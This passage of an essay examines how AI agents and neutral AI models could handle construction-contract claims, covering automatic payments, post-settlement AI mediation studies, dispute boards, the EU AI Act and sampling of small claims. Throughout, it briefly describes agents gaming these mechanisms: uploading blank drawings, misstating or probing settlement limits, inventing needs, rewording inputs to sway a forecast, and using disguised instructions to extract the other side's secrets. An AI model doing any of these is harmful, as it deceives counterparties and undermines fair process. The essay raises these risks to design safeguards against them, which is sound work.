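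Fault for delay is much harder to check. In *Panther v MESC*, a dispute over a building project in Dubai, the contractor applied three times for more time, and the Engineer rejected every application (DIFC Courts, 2023). The first application listed five causes, including late drawings, for which the contractor asked for 62 days. vLex's *FIDIC Contracts* reports that the trial judge later found 325 days of delay, only 19 of which were the contractor's responsibility. A program that treated the Engineer's rejections as final could have charged the contractor for months of delay that it hadn't caused.

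For the water-treatment plant, a program can tell from the drawing log that the drawing came 21 days late, but not whether the crew would have been idle anyway because the pipes were also late. Someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the drawing had been on time, and honest experts can disagree about that. A contract could therefore release the undisputed part of a claim automatically and send the rest to a neutral third party. If the employer accepts that the late drawing cost the contractor at least £100,000, the contractor gets that money while they argue over the other £200,000.

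Automatic payment can be abused. If the trigger is a file in the drawing log, a designer's agent could upload a blank sheet on the due date. A mistake could also release £300,000 before anyone notices, and the employer might never recover it if the contractor went bankrupt. A cap on each release and a two-day pause for objections would reduce both risks. An employer's agent could then object to everything, so the employer should have to pay for any objection that proves groundless.

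### A neutral model after the deal

A language model could also help the parties without enforcing anything. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate in pairs over a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, the pair's first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed, asked what else mattered to them, and proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it.

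Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.90 in the other group. They also thought the deal was fairer. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms on when to pay and how to transfer the domain, which few pairs had thought to include.

The private interviews work because the price is already settled. Before then, a buyer with an urgent launch hides the urgency, because the seller could ask for more. Afterwards the buyer can admit it safely, since the first deal stands unless both parties agree to change it. Earlier software based on the same idea was less successful. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with room to improve their deals did so. Those pairs had to reopen their negotiations, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the new deal for the parties.

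These people had already agreed on a sale, whereas agents in dispute have not. Some of their satisfaction may also have come from the attention of an interview, which the other group didn't get. Still, the method could suit a claim that two agents have just settled. Suppose they agree on £180,000 for the late drawing. The contractor's agent then privately tells the model that its principal is short of cash, and the employer's agent privately tells it that the plant can open a month late. The model might propose £172,000, payment within seven days and three extra weeks to finish. If either principal refuses, the £180,000 settlement stands.

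An agent could abuse this by holding back a term it knows the other side needs and then charging for it in the second round. It could also invent needs during the interview. Barring the model from changing the price would limit the gain from either tactic, but would also rule out the trade of £8,000 for faster payment.

### A neutral model in the dispute itself

Confidential disclosure is harder to arrange before a settlement. Each party could give its limit to a neutral program, which would announce a deal at the midpoint if the limits overlap. If the contractor would accept as little as £140,000 and the employer would pay up to £220,000, they would settle at £180,000. But each side can gain by misstating its limit. If the contractor enters £190,000 and the employer £170,000, the program reports that no deal is possible, although their true limits overlap by £80,000. Repeated tries would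 make this worse, because an agent could change its figure a little each time to find the other side's limit, so it would be safer to allow each side only one entry per claim.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* is the closest test of an AI mediator in a live dispute, and it uses the basketball jersey again. Its 164 participants played the seller against an AI buyer. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human mediator. These differences could be due to chance. The AI mediator calmed the sellers, and it suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Agents may not need calming, but if they are arguing only about the £300,000, a suggestion to trade time for money could help them.

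A model could also prepare each side before a human mediator takes over. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that people reported broadly similar gains in trust and confidence whether they prepared with an AI system or a human mediator. The AI system also guessed participants' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. The study measured how prepared people felt, so it doesn't show that they would settle more often.

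The neutral model's supplier needs to be independent of both companies. Each agent's interview should run separately so that neither agent can use a disguised instruction to extract the other's secrets.

### Dispute boards and AI

A human neutral can decide questions that software can't, such as whether the late drawing or the late pipes stopped the crew. A dispute board appointed at the start of the project already knows the site. The parties could let either agent ask it narrow questions, such as which day the 28 days began, and agree to follow the answers until someone formally refers the dispute. An answer in week five could save them from preparing a £300,000 case around the wrong date. A limit of perhaps two questions a month would stop an agent from using the board to wear the other side down.

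Dispute board members can use AI to prepare for a decision but not to make it. White & Case's *Smart dispute boards* describes guidelines that the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, the profession's international body, published in 2024. The guidelines allow members to use AI to summarise documents, do legal research, and review claims for delay and money. Members must check the output, protect confidential data and remain responsible for every decision. Everyone involved must disclose any planned use of AI, so a contractor whose agent wrote its delay analysis would have to tell the board.

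The EU's AI Act may add further duties. It treats some systems that help resolve disputes as high-risk, and the rules for those systems apply from 2 December 2027. White & Case say it isn't yet clear whether the Act covers dispute boards. A tool that applies the contract to the facts seems more likely to count as high-risk than one that searches files or puts events in order.

Besides its AI-assisted arbitrator, the American Arbitration Association launched a Resolution Simulator in March 2026 to help parties predict results. White & Case cites a study in which decisions made by people and AI together matched human outcomes 92.4% of the time and took minutes instead of two days. The firm expects lower rates on real construction cases.

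A shared forecast could restore a settlement range. In the earlier example, the contractor put its chance of winning at 80% and the employer put it at 40%, so no settlement suited both. Suppose they agree to run the claim through one simulator before going to adjudication, and it gives the contractor a 60% chance. If each side moves halfway towards that figure, the contractor accepts anything above £170,000 and the employer pays anything below £190,000. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate, but both sides have to trust it. They should run the simulator only once, on a joint file. Otherwise each agent could reword its account until the forecast favoured its own side, and the two sides would end up as far apart as before.

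### Small claims and too many messages

None of these neutrals is worth paying for a £2,000 claim. The parties could instead agree that the contractor will give notice of small events at once, and that the parties will value those events together every quarter. With 200 small claims a year, each batch would contain about 50, worth £100,000 at face value. Checking all of them would take 150 hours, at three hours each. If a neutral checked ten chosen at random and applied the average result to the rest, the work would take 30 hours.

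Sampling makes the payment somewhat less accurate. If half of the claims are good, the contractor should receive £50,000, but a payment based on a sample of ten would typically be about £14,000 too high or too low. The errors should partly cancel out over several quarters. The neutral has to draw the sample after the batch closes, because an agent with advance notice of the sample could prepare those ten claims well and fill the rest of the batch with poor ones.

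Charging the contractor a fee for each rejected claim would discourage weak claims. If the fee were £180, the cost of three hours' checking, a £2,000 claim that costs £20 to prepare would be worth sending only if its chance of success were above about 9%, up from 1% without the fee. A claim with a 50% chance would still bring in £890 on average after costs. The employer should pay the same fee when a neutral overturns its rejection, since otherwise its agent could reject every claim and collect the fees.

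The companies could also limit how many messages count as received each week. Suppose the limit is ten quotations and the contractor's agent sends 40 at once. The first ten count immediately and the last ten count three weeks later, so under NEC4's two-week reply period the Project Manager has five weeks to answer the last ten. An agent might get around the limit by merging 40 changes into one quotation, so the contract would need to define a quotation as the price of a single change.

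Such a limit should never apply to notices. If the notice for the late drawing were sent on day 28 and were the eleventh message of that week, the limit would block it and the contractor would lose its claim.
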